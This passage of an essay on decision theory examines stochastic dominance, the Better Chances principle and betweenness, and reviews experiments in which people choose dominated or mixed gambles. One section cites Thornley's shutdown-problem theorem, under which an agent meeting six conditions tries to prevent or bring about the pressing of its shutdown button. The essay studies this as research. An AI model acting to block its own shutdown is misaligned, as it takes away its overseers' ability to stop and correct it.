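# Human violations of stochastic dominance and the Better Chances principle

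## Lotteries, stochastic dominance and Better Chances

Decision theorists use stochastic dominance to rank gambles. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some level. Better Chances is the closely related principle that anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of getting X in place of Y. Both principles follow from expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under risk, in which a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Yet psychologists have built pairs of gambles from which most people choose the dominated one. Researchers disagree about whether these choices are mistakes, and the answer affects how safely we can assume that people or machines satisfy Better Chances.

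### Lotteries and preferences

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome together with its stated probability is called a branch. A ticket that pays $20 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is a lottery with two branches. A sure $10 is also a lottery, with one branch of probability 1. The outcomes need not be money. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley treats them as whole sequences of states of the world and actions by an agent. He treats the probabilities as the agent's own beliefs, whereas in a typical experiment the experimenter shows them on the screen.

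Thornley defines preference, indifference and preferential gaps in terms of weak preference, which means liking one option at least as much as another. An agent prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X. It is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither to the other. Slightly improving one option distinguishes indifference from a gap. Suppose someone has no preference between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100, and the sure sum then rises to $41. If she was indifferent, she will now prefer the $41, but if she still has no preference, she had a gap. Completeness, an axiom of expected utility theory, rules out preferential gaps.

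Lotteries can be prizes in other lotteries. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Y gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Y otherwise. Let X be a sure $10 and Y the coin toss for $20. Then 0.6X + 0.4Y gives a 60% chance of $10, a 20% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of nothing. Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that only the final odds matter, but a person who enjoys suspense might prefer a two-stage draw to a single draw with the same final odds. The section *Preferences and Utility* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* rules out this preference with an axiom nicknamed "no fun in gambling", under which an agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes the same overall probabilities. If an agent does enjoy gambling, the textbook counts the enjoyment as part of the outcome.

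### Stochastic dominance

Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, define dominance through the chance of winning some amount x or more. Lottery A dominates lottery B if that chance is at least as high under A for every x, and strictly higher for at least one x. (This is first-order dominance; weaker orders exist, but they play no part in what follows.)

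In an invented example, lottery A pays $100 with probability 30%, $50 with probability 40% and nothing with probability 30%. Lottery B pays $100 with probability 20%, $50 with probability 45% and nothing with probability 35%. B has the better chance of paying exactly $50, so comparing the chances of each prize separately doesn't settle which lottery is better. The definition of stochastic dominance instead uses cumulative chances, meaning the total probability of winning each sum or more.

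| Winnings of at least | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% | 20% |
| $50 | 70% | 65% |
| $0 | 100% | 100% |

A gives a higher chance than B in two rows and the same chance in the last, so A dominates B. Amounts between the prizes don't need separate rows, because the chance of winning at least $70, for example, is the same as the chance of winning $100.

In many pairs of gambles, neither dominates the other. Suppose lottery C pays $100 with probability 45%, $50 with probability 10% and nothing with probability 45%. C gives a better chance than A of winning $100 (45% against 30%) but a worse chance of winning at least $50 (55% against 70%). Both have an average payout of $50. A cautious person will choose A and a bolder person will choose C, and neither choice violates dominance.

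Where dominance does hold, tastes of that kind drop out. Write u for the utility of a sum of money. The expected utility of A exceeds that of B by

0.05 × [u($50) − u($0)] + 0.10 × [u($100) − u($50)],

where 0.05 and 0.10 are the differences between the columns of the table. Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. How steeply utility rises, and hence how much the person dislikes risk, affects the size of A's lead but never its sign.

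The same conclusion follows without utilities. Each lottery can be represented as a row of 100 tickets, ordered from best to worst. Both lotteries pay $100 on the first 20 tickets. On the next 10, A pays $100 and B pays $50. Both pay $50 on the next 35. On the next 5, A pays $50 and B pays nothing, and the last 30 pay nothing in either lottery. A therefore pays at least as much as B on every ticket, and $50 more on 15.

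This layout splits A's 30% branch for $100 into branches of 20% and 10%, which is called event-splitting. The reverse, coalescing, merges branches that have the same outcome by adding their probabilities. Two gambles whose branches match one for one in probability, like the two rows of tickets, are in canonical split form.

Coalescing is also the name of the principle that merging or splitting branches in this way should leave preferences unchanged. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues combine it with two other principles to derive dominance for the gambles in their experiments, and the same derivation works for A and B. Outcome monotonicity says that raising one outcome and leaving everything else alone improves a gamble. Raising the 10% branch of B's split form from $50 to $100, and then the 5% branch from nothing to $50, improves it twice and turns it into A's split form. By transitivity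 (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z), A's split form should therefore be preferred to B's. By coalescing, the same preference should hold for the lotteries as first described. Anyone who prefers B to A must therefore violate at least one of the three principles.

Coalescing is easy to overlook because much of decision theory builds it into the notation. For Thornley, a lottery is a function that assigns probabilities to outcomes, so a 20% branch and a 10% branch that both pay $100 are by definition a 30% chance of $100. But a person who sees the split and combined versions on a screen sees two different displays, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that she will treat them alike.

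### Better Chances

A gamble can be plainly better than another in more than one way. Birnbaum and Thompson (1996) distinguish a gamble that offers a better prize at the same odds from a gamble that offers better odds of the preferred prize. Better Chances concerns the odds. In Thornley's formulation it runs as follows. Take any lotteries X and Y, and any probabilities p and q with p > q. Then:

the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

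Put loosely, to prefer X to Y is to want probability moved from Y to X.

When X and Y are sure sums of money, Better Chances coincides with stochastic dominance. Let X be $100 and Y be nothing, and compare a 60% chance of the $100 with a 50% chance. Better Chances requires anyone who prefers $100 to nothing to prefer the 60% lottery. That lottery also dominates the other, because it has a higher chance of paying at least $100 and both are certain to pay at least $0. For any two sums, the lottery with the higher chance of the larger sum dominates, and Better Chances ranks it higher for anyone who prefers more money to less. In Thornley's statement of the principle, however, X and Y can be any lotteries, and sure sums are only the simplest case.

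The Better Chances principle comes from monotonicity, an assumption in the expected utility theory of the 1940s and 1950s. An early form of monotonicity covered only lotteries between the best and worst prizes, and ranked them by the chance of the best. This was enough because the other axioms allow a theorist to replace every intermediate prize with an equally good lottery between the best and worst. Any gamble then reduces to a single probability of winning the best prize, and monotonicity ranks gambles by that probability.

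Mountaineers were already a familiar problem for the principle. A climber prefers life to death, yet prefers climbing, which carries some risk of death, to staying safely at home. The standard reply is that a successful climb, with its thrill and danger, is a different prize from being alive at home. That seems right about climbers, but if describing the outcomes more finely can reconcile any odd preference with the principle, no choice could ever count against it. Small cash prizes drawn by lot leave much less room for such redescription, which is one reason to take experiments with them seriously.

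Modern teaching materials on AI keep the axiom. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* states it in nearly Thornley's form, with the outcomes allowed to be lotteries, and a set of course slides, *Rational Decisions*, lists a version among the constraints on a rational agent's preferences. The textbook's axiom runs only from a preference between outcomes to a preference between mixtures, whereas Thornley's runs both ways. The difference hardly matters for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose such an agent prefers the mixture with more X but does not prefer X to Y. It must then either prefer Y or be indifferent. If it prefers Y, the one-way axiom requires it to prefer the mixture with more Y. If it is indifferent, the textbook's substitutability axiom lets it swap X for Y inside a lottery at no loss, so the mixtures are equally good. Both results contradict the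 supposition. But if an agent has a preferential gap between X and Y, the two-way version also forbids it to prefer any mixture of the two to any other.

This matters for AI because Better Chances is one of six conditions in a theorem of Thornley's about agents that can interfere with their own shutdown button. Roughly, an agent that meets all six will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers it pressed. Thornley looks for a condition that a useful agent could do without, and discusses Better Chances in a single sentence, calling it "a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty". Humans mostly act at least minimally sensibly under uncertainty, so we can check this claim by looking at whether they satisfy Better Chances.

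### What a violation can show

Evidence about human choices can bear on how people choose, how they ought to choose, and how an artificial agent will choose, but it is not equally informative about all three. Thornley divides decision theory similarly, into a descriptive branch about actual agents, a normative branch about rational agents, and a "constructive" branch about how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way.

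Many generalisations in economics about how people choose are also claims about how they ought to choose (Hausman 2023). An experiment in which most people choose a dominated gamble refutes the generalisation, but not necessarily the norm. How much it threatens the norm depends on how the norm's defenders justify it. The AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that obeys its axioms, including monotonicity. Experiments can't refute this because it is a definition, and the textbook leaves readers to judge whether it matches their own notion of rationality. The *Rational Decisions* slides make the stronger claim that breaking the constraints is self-evidently irrational. Experiments can test that claim, since it is partly about what people find evident.

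We can't predict what artificial agents will do just from how people behave or from a norm about how agents should behave. Thornley describes deep learning, the method behind the most capable AI systems, as an enormous automated process of trial and error whose overseers have little idea what goes on inside the result. An agent trained this way might satisfy Better Chances because competent action demands it, or it might violate the principle as people do, and finding out requires testing the agent itself.

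Much also depends on why a violation happened. The person may have misread the options and mistaken the dominated gamble for the better one. She may have made a random slip by losing concentration or pressing the wrong key. Or she may see which gamble dominates, prefer the other, and stand by that preference on reflection.

To check whether participants misread the gambles, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues ask them both which gamble they prefer and which is more likely to yield a better outcome. Participants who choose the dominated gamble both times have misjudged the odds, but those who prefer it even though they say the dominating gamble is more likely to do better have knowingly violated dominance.

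Researchers estimate slips by repeating the same choice and fitting a "true and error" model. Suppose a share t of people truly prefer the dominated gamble, and everyone responds against their true preference with probability e each time. The dominated gamble then gets a share t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e of the choices. The share of people who switch between two presentations is 2e(1 − e), which doesn't depend on t, so the error rate can be calculated from switching alone. If 18% of people switch, e is 10% (assuming that people err less than half the time). With that error rate and no true preference for the dominated gamble, slips would produce violations in 10% of choices, and only 1% of people would violate dominance twice in a row. If a majority chooses the dominated gamble both times, slips at that rate can't explain it.

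The effect of reflection is harder to test, because testing it requires explaining the principle and letting people revise their choices. A violation counts here as a mistake if the person would withdraw it once she understood its implications, and as intentional if she would keep it. Violations caused by misreadings and slips are usually mistakes. A knowing violation could be either, since a person can see which gamble has the better odds without having thought through the implications of rejecting it.

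A stable misreading is as useful as any other regularity for predicting what people will do. It is weak evidence against the norm, however, because the person who misread would accept the principle once she saw the problem clearly. An intentional violation by somebody who understands the case at least reflects a judgment against the principle. A more capable artificial agent should misread fewer gambles, so there is some reason to expect violations caused by misreading to become rarer as capability grows, but no similar reason to expect this of a preference that survives reflection.

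## How Better Chances differs from stochastic dominance

Better Chances and stochastic dominance give the same ranking when the X and Y in Better Chances are sure sums of money. They can differ when X and Y are themselves lotteries. Thornley's theorem depends on applying Better Chances to lotteries, because an agent that can interfere with its shutdown button is choosing between mixtures of two lotteries, one over what would happen if someone pressed the button and one over what would happen if nobody did. Applied to lotteries, Better Chances amounts to what economists call betweenness, the principle that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. People often violate betweenness even when they respect dominance.

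### Why Better Chances amounts to betweenness

Under Betweenness, someone who prefers X to Y also prefers X to any mixture of the two, and any such mixture to Y. If she is indifferent between X and Y, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture.

If an agent prefers X to Y, Better Chances implies that the agent ranks every genuine mixture of the two strictly below X and strictly above Y. Setting p = 1 turns pX + (1 − p)Y into X, so the agent must prefer X to qX + (1 − q)Y for every q below 1. Setting q = 0 turns qX + (1 − q)Y into Y, so the agent must prefer pX + (1 − p)Y to Y for every p above 0.

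The part about indifference follows because Better Chances is a biconditional, so a preference between two mixtures of X and Y implies a preference between X and Y. An agent that is indifferent between X and Y therefore has no preference between any two mixtures of them and, given completeness, is indifferent among all the mixtures.

To show the converse, suppose that an agent satisfies betweenness and prefers X to Y, and take any p > q. Let M be the mixture with more X in it, pX + (1 − p)Y. The agent prefers M to Y, either by betweenness or because p = 1 and M is simply X. The mixture with less X is itself a mixture of M and Y:

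qX + (1 − q)Y = (q/p)M + (1 − q/p)Y.

For example, a 30% chance of X is the same as a 50% chance of getting a 60% chance of X. Since the agent prefers M to Y, betweenness implies that they also prefer M to this mixture. (If q = 0, the mixture is just Y, which is also worse than M.) So the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of X, as Better Chances requires. If the agent's preferences are complete, the other direction follows as it did for the textbook's one-way axiom, with betweenness in place of substitutability.

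Experimenters can use this equivalence to test whether people satisfy Better Chances. Nobody who satisfies the principle can prefer a mixture of lotteries X and Y to both X and Y, because preferring the mixture to Y would imply preferring X to Y, and preferring the mixture to X would imply preferring Y to X. By the same reasoning, they can't prefer both lotteries to the mixture. These arguments don't assume completeness, so the test also applies to people with preferential gaps.

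### Keeping dominance and breaking Better Chances

Once there are three possible outcomes, an agent can satisfy either principle and violate the other.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory is rank-dependent, meaning that it weights an outcome by its rank in the lottery as well as by its probability. An agent who follows it starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement and the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only 25% of that improvement.

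Let Y give a utility of 1 for sure, and let X give an even chance of 0 or 4.4. An even mixture of X and Y gives 4.4 with probability 25%, 1 with probability 50% and 0 with probability 25%. The three lotteries have these values:

- Y: 1
- X: 0.5² × 4.4 = 1.1
- even mixture: 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3.4 = 0.775

In the last line, 0.75 is the chance of getting at least 1, and 0.25 is the chance of getting a further 3.4. The agent prefers X to Y but prefers Y to an even chance of X or Y. Better Chances, with p = 0.5 and q = 0, rules this out.

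The values follow from how the agent discounts small chances. Moving halfway from Y to X gives up the certainty of 1, which the agent values highly, for a 25% chance of 4.4, which it discounts heavily. Moving the rest of the way gives up less, because the certainty is already gone, and gains more, because the agent discounts the higher chance of 4.4 less heavily. If m is the chance of X, the mixture is worth 1 − m + 1.1m², which stays below 1 until m reaches 10/11. The agent would therefore swap Y for X, but not for a 90% chance of X and a 10% chance of keeping Y.

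Yet this agent never violates dominance. Since r rises with p, the higher cumulative chances of a dominating lottery always give it a higher value. Dominance doesn't constrain the agent's choices in the example, because none of the three lotteries dominates another. (Whether caution of this kind is reasonable is a separate question, which comes up later.)

### Keeping Better Chances and breaking dominance

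The opposite case uses weighted utility theory, in which each outcome has a weight as well as a utility. The agent values a lottery by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, with each utility counted in proportion to the outcome's probability times its weight. If all the weights are equal, this average is the lottery's expected utility.

Suppose three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2 and weights 1, 1 and 0.1. The low weight on the best prize has no effect when the agent gets that prize for sure, since an average of one number is that number. But it matters in a gamble:

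- even chance of 0 or 1: (0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5
- even chance of 0 or 2: (0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.18

The agent prefers an even chance of 0 or 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, although the latter dominates.

It still satisfies Better Chances everywhere. The value of a mixture of X and Y is an average of their values, and X's weight in that average grows with the probability of X, so raising that probability raises the mixture's value exactly when X is worth more than Y. In the example, the even chance of 0 or 2 is worth more than 0 and less than 2, and the even chance of 0 or 1 is worth more than 0 and less than 1. The dominance violation comes from comparing a mixture of 0 and 2 with a mixture of 0 and 1, but Better Chances only compares different mixtures of the same two lotteries.

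Economists often draw lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, with the chance of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical axis. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them. Indifference curves connect lotteries that an agent finds equally good. Dominance makes these curves slope upwards, since only a higher chance of the best outcome can make up for a higher chance of the worst. Better Chances makes the curves straight, and expected utility makes them straight and parallel. The risk-weighted agent's curves slope upwards but bend, while the weighted-utility agent has straight curves, some of which slope downwards.

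Many of the theories economists proposed in the 1980s to replace expected utility kept betweenness, including weighted utility and Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (Prelec, 1990, *A “Pseudo-endowment” Effect, and its Implications for Some Recent Nonexpected Utility Models*). Rank-dependent theories dropped it. The table compares these theories with some others that matter for the experiments.

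| Theory | How a lottery gets its value | Dominance | Better Chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average utility, weighted by probability | Yes | Yes |
| Gul's disappointment aversion | As expected utility, with extra weight on outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted utility | Average utility, weighted by probability and by a weight for each outcome | Only for suitable weights | Yes |
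| Rank-dependent theories (Buchak's, cumulative prospect theory) | Weights depend on an outcome's rank and probability | Yes | Only where they reduce to expected utility |
| Cautious expected utility | Several utility functions each give a sure sum as good as the lottery, and the lowest sum counts | Yes | Not in general |
| Original prospect theory (formula only) | Each probability converted separately into a weight | No | No |
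| Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model | Weighted average over the branches as displayed | No | No |

The entry for original prospect theory leaves out a preliminary stage in which people discard gambles they recognise as dominated. The next section gives the full calculation for the TAX model.

### Direct tests of betweenness

Prelec tested betweenness on 33 Harvard undergraduates with three gambles, each of which otherwise paid nothing:

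- C: a 34% chance of $20,000
- D: a 1% chance of $30,000 and a 32% chance of $20,000
- E: a 17% chance of $30,000

D is a mixture of 16/17 C and 1/17 E. Anyone who prefers C to E should therefore prefer C to D. But 94% of the students chose C over E, 82% chose D over C, and 76% did both.

Prelec explains the pattern with lottery tickets. Someone who holds C has 34 tickets out of 100, each for $20,000. Most students would trade two of them for a single $30,000 ticket, which gives D. But they would not trade all 34 at the same rate, which gives E. The first $30,000 ticket adds a new possibility to the gamble and only slightly lowers the overall chance of winning. After enough trades, further $30,000 tickets no longer seem worth the drop in that chance.

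Neither indifference nor careless slips can easily explain these numbers. Students who were indifferent among all three gambles and picked at random would have made this pair of choices about a quarter of the time. If they satisfied Better Chances and preferred C to E, they could choose D over C only by slipping. As long as people slip less than half the time, slips could not raise D's share much above half. The sample is small, but Prelec describes an earlier experiment by Colin Camerer with a similar pattern. In that experiment, 72% of participants would give up 20 percentage points of a 60% chance of $10,000 to get a 10% chance of $25,000, but 78% would not give up 40 points to get a 20% chance of $25,000.

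In most of the other violations Camerer found with gains, people instead disliked mixtures. Later studies also differ on the direction. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reviews of this research, both of which conclude that people frequently violate betweenness, though some studies find more attraction to mixtures and others more aversion. This disagreement is a problem for anyone looking for a single theory of choice, but both patterns violate Better Chances.

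Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, found widespread violations of betweenness and ruled out intransitive preferences as the cause. The violations were less systematic when participants saw a mixture in compound form, as a lottery whose prizes were other lotteries. Participants therefore treated the two-stage version differently from the single-stage version with the same final odds, though Thornley's framework treats them as the same lottery. Some violations thus depend on how the experimenter displays the mixture, and a person who thinks of it as "a chance of X, otherwise Y" may be closer to satisfying Better Chances.

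### People who choose to randomize

The researchers built the mixtures in the experiments above, but more recent experiments let people make their own. If someone answers the same question three times and one answer is chosen at random to count, giving X twice and Y once produces a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Y.

Choosing such a mixture need not violate Better Chances. The principle forbids strictly preferring the mixture to both X and Y, but the person may choose it for other reasons. She may be indifferent among all three options. She may have a preferential gap and use the mixture to settle a choice that she can't otherwise make. Or her answers may vary through error or changing moods.

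Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to separate these explanations with 80 UCLA students. Each question offered two lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. One of the hard questions offered a choice between $1.90 on three faces and $3.85 on the fourth, or $0.80 on two faces and $4.70 on the other two. When the experimenters repeated questions without warning, with other questions in between, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one. Those changes could be noise, but 71% still changed their answer to at least one question when they were later told that each would appear three times in a row.

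The students hardly ever switched answers when one lottery dominated the other. At most 6% switched on any such question when the repetitions were far apart, and nobody switched on the one dominance question that appeared three times in a row. General carelessness would have produced more switching on these questions. Agranov and Ortoleva also reject indifference as an explanation, because it should be rare and occur mainly when two lotteries have nearly the same expected utility. Differences in estimated expected utility explained little of the switching. Among students who gave different answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

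The students could also pay one token, worth five cents, for a simulated coin flip to choose between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Indifference can't explain this, because if X and Y are equally good, Better Chances makes a free coin flip as good as either, so a flip that costs five cents is worse. A preferential gap can explain it, because someone who can't rank X against the free flip may also be unable to rank X against the flip minus five cents. She could then pay for the flip without preferring it to X, and so without violating Better Chances.

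The same ambiguity affects a later experiment in which participants could choose the probability of each option. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that people choosing between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing wanted, on average, to randomize for every sure sum between $5.30 and $12. Someone indifferent between the gamble and $6 would take $7 rather than randomize. The wide range therefore rules out indifference, but it could reflect either a strict taste for mixtures or an inability to decide.

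Their overview describes similar behaviour in work by Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker, where 53% of participants let a free coin flip decide for them. The same researchers studied a German university admissions system in which applicants submitted several rankings of universities at once and only one, drawn at random, counted. About 14% submitted rankings that disagreed with one another for no strategic reason. Both results are compatible with indifference, so neither counts against Better Chances on its own.

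*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the original pattern and found that task difficulty did not explain it. People randomized more when salient features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the chances of their extreme outcomes. These results are evidence against simple confusion as the cause, but people might respond to such a conflict either by hedging or by failing to decide.

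In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) gave 144 students 79 tasks in which they moved a slider to mix two lotteries over $2, $10 and $30, while a pie chart showed the resulting odds. About 94% of the students chose a mixture of the two lotteries at least once, and only one student's choices were consistent with expected utility.

Choices that don't fit expected utility can still satisfy Better Chances, as weighted utility does, but the experiment's design allows a stricter test. Each slider ran from one of eight reference lotteries to another lottery. An agent that satisfies both dominance and Better Chances has straight indifference lines, with only one through each reference lottery. It could therefore be indifferent along the whole slider in at most one distinct task per reference lottery, or about eight in total. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview,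 the students mixed in roughly 45% of their choices, or about 35 of the 79 tasks each. Indifference can explain only a small part of this mixing.

However, sliders may encourage mixing for its own sake. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) reports a follow-up experiment by John Rehbeck and Samantha Stelnicki that offered people mixtures of two sums of money, one larger than the other. More than 70% of the mixtures they created gave some chance of the smaller sum. Hedging can't explain this, because the larger sum is better whatever happens. If people choose a chance of less money on a slider, a middle setting is weak evidence that they prefer the mixture to both of its parts.

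### Separating a taste for mixtures from noise

Adeney used a more direct test, offering people their own mixtures again. In an online experiment, 900 participants first mixed pairs of lotteries. Each participant then chose between one of her mixtures and one of the original lotteries, and could again mix the two. Someone who had built the mixture because she preferred it to everything else available should now put all the weight on it.

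In the main version of the experiment, participants who had built a genuine mixture put at least 90% of the weight on it only about 15% of the time, compared with the 18% expected from random slider settings. When Adeney told participants that one of the lotteries would be a preferred lottery from the first part, the figure rose to 24%. This suggests that some participants who weren't told had not recognised their own mixtures.

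The results fitted noise better. On Adeney's version of this account, people have ordinary preferences that satisfy betweenness, and they give more than half the weight to the lottery they prefer. Someone who gave X 70% of the weight against Y should therefore give X more than half the weight against that 70/30 mixture. About 76% of the relevant choices fitted this prediction. If that account is right, most mixing is compatible with a preference ordering that satisfies Better Chances, and these people would do better with X than with the mixture they made.

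The noise account passes this test more easily, though. A person with a real taste for mixtures counts as having one only if she sets the slider almost perfectly, whereas a setting fits the noise account if it is on the correct side of the midpoint. Random settings fit the noise account about 60% of the time, or 68% after adjusting for the mixtures people built. The noise account's score of 76% is better than chance, but it doesn't mean that noise explains three-quarters of mixing. The low score for a taste for mixtures is more informative, since it suggests that stable, strict preferences explain a minority of the mixtures people build.

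Adeney found little sign of indecision. Participants could decline to choose and receive an undisclosed mixture of the lotteries, but they did this for only about 9% of the first set of questions. Someone who can't rank X against Y should also struggle to rank X against a mixture of the two, yet participants who declined a question still answered the related one later 76% of the time. Adeney notes that the rate of declining probably understates indecision, because people tend to prefer answering a question to skipping it.

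McGranaghan and colleagues reach a different result with a method that deals with noise by averaging. They asked 2,102 people recruited online to state the prize that would make a gamble as good as a sure sum. When the sure sum was $15 and the gamble gave a 50% chance of the prize, the average participant needed a prize of $38. The researchers then replaced the gamble with a mixture of 80% the sure $15 and 20% the gamble, which gave an 80% chance of $15, a 10% chance of the prize and a 10% chance of nothing. The average participant now needed a prize of only $29.

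Better Chances requires the same answer both times, because if $15 for sure is exactly as good as a 50% chance of $38, it is also as good as any mixture of the two. But the average answers imply that people prefer the mixture to either part when the prize is $38. A risk-neutral person would ask for $30 in both cases, so the average participant demanded an $8 premium for the plain gamble and none for the mixture.

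Random errors can't easily produce this gap, because errors that are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it cancel out in a large sample. A general pull towards the middle of the response scale doesn't explain it either. The scale ran from $15 to $65 in both tasks, so a stronger pull on the mixture question would have raised the $29 towards the midpoint of $40. On average, participants preferred mixtures for most of the 20 combinations of probabilities tested. The preference was strongest when the gamble had a low chance of winning and made up a small part of the mixture. The same people showed the same pattern when they later made ordinary choices between two options.

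The average preference for mixtures can be positive even if some people don't prefer them. The researchers estimate that real differences between people account for only about a quarter of the variation in their measure of mixture preference, and noise accounts for the rest. One person's answers are therefore a poor guide to whether she violates Better Chances. But since the average was positive, some people must really have preferred mixtures, unless the errors were systematically biased.

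These findings are compatible with Adeney's. Adeney's participants mostly mixed pairs of risky lotteries that had similar average payoffs, and the choice between them mattered little. McGranaghan and colleagues mixed a sure sum with a gamble that had a higher average payoff. Such a mixture is attractive because it keeps a high chance of winning something and adds a small chance of winning much more.

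Most existing theories don't predict this preference. Gul's theory implies that people are indifferent to the mixture, and some theories of loss aversion imply that people dislike it. Cautious expected utility can explain why people mix two risky lotteries, but it implies indifference when one of the two is an equally good sure sum. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore propose a model of "upside potential", in which people add a bonus to a lottery's expected utility. The bonus is the total chance of winning something multiplied by the expected value that people place on the winnings.

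In a simple version, utility equals money and each dollar of winnings counts as 8/11 in the bonus. The sure $15 is then worth 15 + 1 × (8/11) × 15 ≈ 25.9. A 50% chance of $38 is worth 19 + 0.5 × (8/11) × 19, which is also about 25.9. The mixture has an average payoff of $15.80 and a 90% chance of winning something, so it is worth 15.8 + 0.9 × (8/11) × 15.8 ≈ 26.1. The mixture is worth more than either of its parts, which violates Better Chances. But raising a prize or improving its odds never lowers a lottery's value in this model, so the model can't explain why anyone would choose a dominated gamble.

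## Experiments in which splitting a branch reverses the choice

People do choose dominated gambles when the display hides the dominance. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, showed this with lotteries drawn from boxes of marbles. Each participant chose one of two boxes, and the colour of a randomly drawn marble determined the payoff. In one version of the problem, both boxes had the same number of marbles of each colour:

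| Colour | Share of marbles | Dominated box | Dominating box |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Red | 6% | win $45 | win $45 |
| Green | 1% | win $30 | win $45 |
| Blue | 1% | lose $15 | lose $10 |
| Yellow | 2% | lose $15 | lose $15 |

The dominating box pays at least as much for every colour, and more for green and blue. All 88 people who saw this version chose it.

Another 124 people saw the same two lotteries with fewer branches. Tversky and Kahneman had merged any branches of a lottery that had the same payoff, and relabelled the colours to match:

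| Colour | Dominated box | Dominating box |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90%: $0 | 90%: $0 |
| Red | 6%: win $45 | 7%: win $45 |
| Green | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $10 |
| Yellow | 3%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |

The odds of every payoff are the same as before, but 58% of this group chose the dominated box. They knew that one in ten of them would play their chosen lottery for real, so they had some reason to choose carefully.

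Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the second display masks the dominance. A green marble now wins $30 in the dominated box and loses $10 in the dominating box, so the dominated box seems to have an advantage. It also has two winning colours and one losing colour, while the dominating box has one winning colour and two losing ones. They compared the effect to an optical illusion in which the shorter of two lines looks longer until a frame around them makes the true lengths obvious.

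The cause is unclear from this experiment because the two versions differ in several ways. Merging the branches also changed which payoffs shared a colour and how many branches led to a gain or a loss. The 58% is not reliably different from an even split, so some people may have been confused and guessed.

Tversky and Kahneman blamed the colours, because their own theory ruled out an effect of merging. In their original prospect theory, people merge branches with the same outcome before they evaluate a gamble. *Evidence against prospect theories in gambles with positive, negative, and mixed consequences* (Birnbaum, 2006) quotes Kahneman's later account of why he and Tversky added this step. Their formula valued two separate 1% chances of $100 above a single 2% chance, but they were sure that people would treat the two as equivalent.

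### Event-splitting effects

Economists then found that merging and splitting do affect choices. Suppose a lottery pays a prize on tickets 1 to 20. Listing the prize twice, once for tickets 1 to 10 and again for tickets 11 to 20, doesn't change the odds but tends to make the lottery more attractive, which is called an event-splitting effect.

Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, separated the effect of splitting from regret, which people may feel when another option would have paid more in the same circumstances. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that regret influences choices, but had not controlled for splitting. When Starmer and Sugden controlled for it, splitting appeared to explain most of the earlier results. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, confirmed this and found the same pattern when participants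 had incomplete information about the lotteries.

Splitting an event can add a prize to one lottery's description and a zero to the other's. It might therefore change people's choices because they like seeing more prizes or because they dislike seeing more zeros. Humphrey (2001), in *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?*, still found the effect after controlling for the extra zeros, which supports the first explanation. But he did not find it in every case, so a dislike of zeros probably contributes.

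The psychologist Duncan Luce was unconvinced by the early studies because they compared the choices of different groups of people. In later experiments, Michael Birnbaum answered this objection by giving the same people both versions of a choice.

### Birnbaum's recipe

Birnbaum predicted that splitting branches in a particular way would make most people violate dominance, and he published the prediction before anyone had tested it. His method starts with a root gamble that gives a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12.

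1. Split the $12 branch into two 5% branches and raise one of them to $14. This makes a better gamble, G+, which pays $96 with probability 90%, $14 with probability 5% and $12 with probability 5%.
2. Return to the root gamble, split the $96 branch into branches of 85% and 5%, and lower the 5% branch to $90. This makes a worse gamble, G−, which pays $96 with probability 85%, $90 with probability 5% and $12 with probability 10%.

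G+ dominates G− because it has a higher chance of paying at least $96 (90% against 85%) and at least $14 (95% against 90%), and the same chance of paying at least $90 or at least $12. Its average payoff is 40 cents higher. But G+ has one large prize and two small ones, while G− has two large prizes and one small one.

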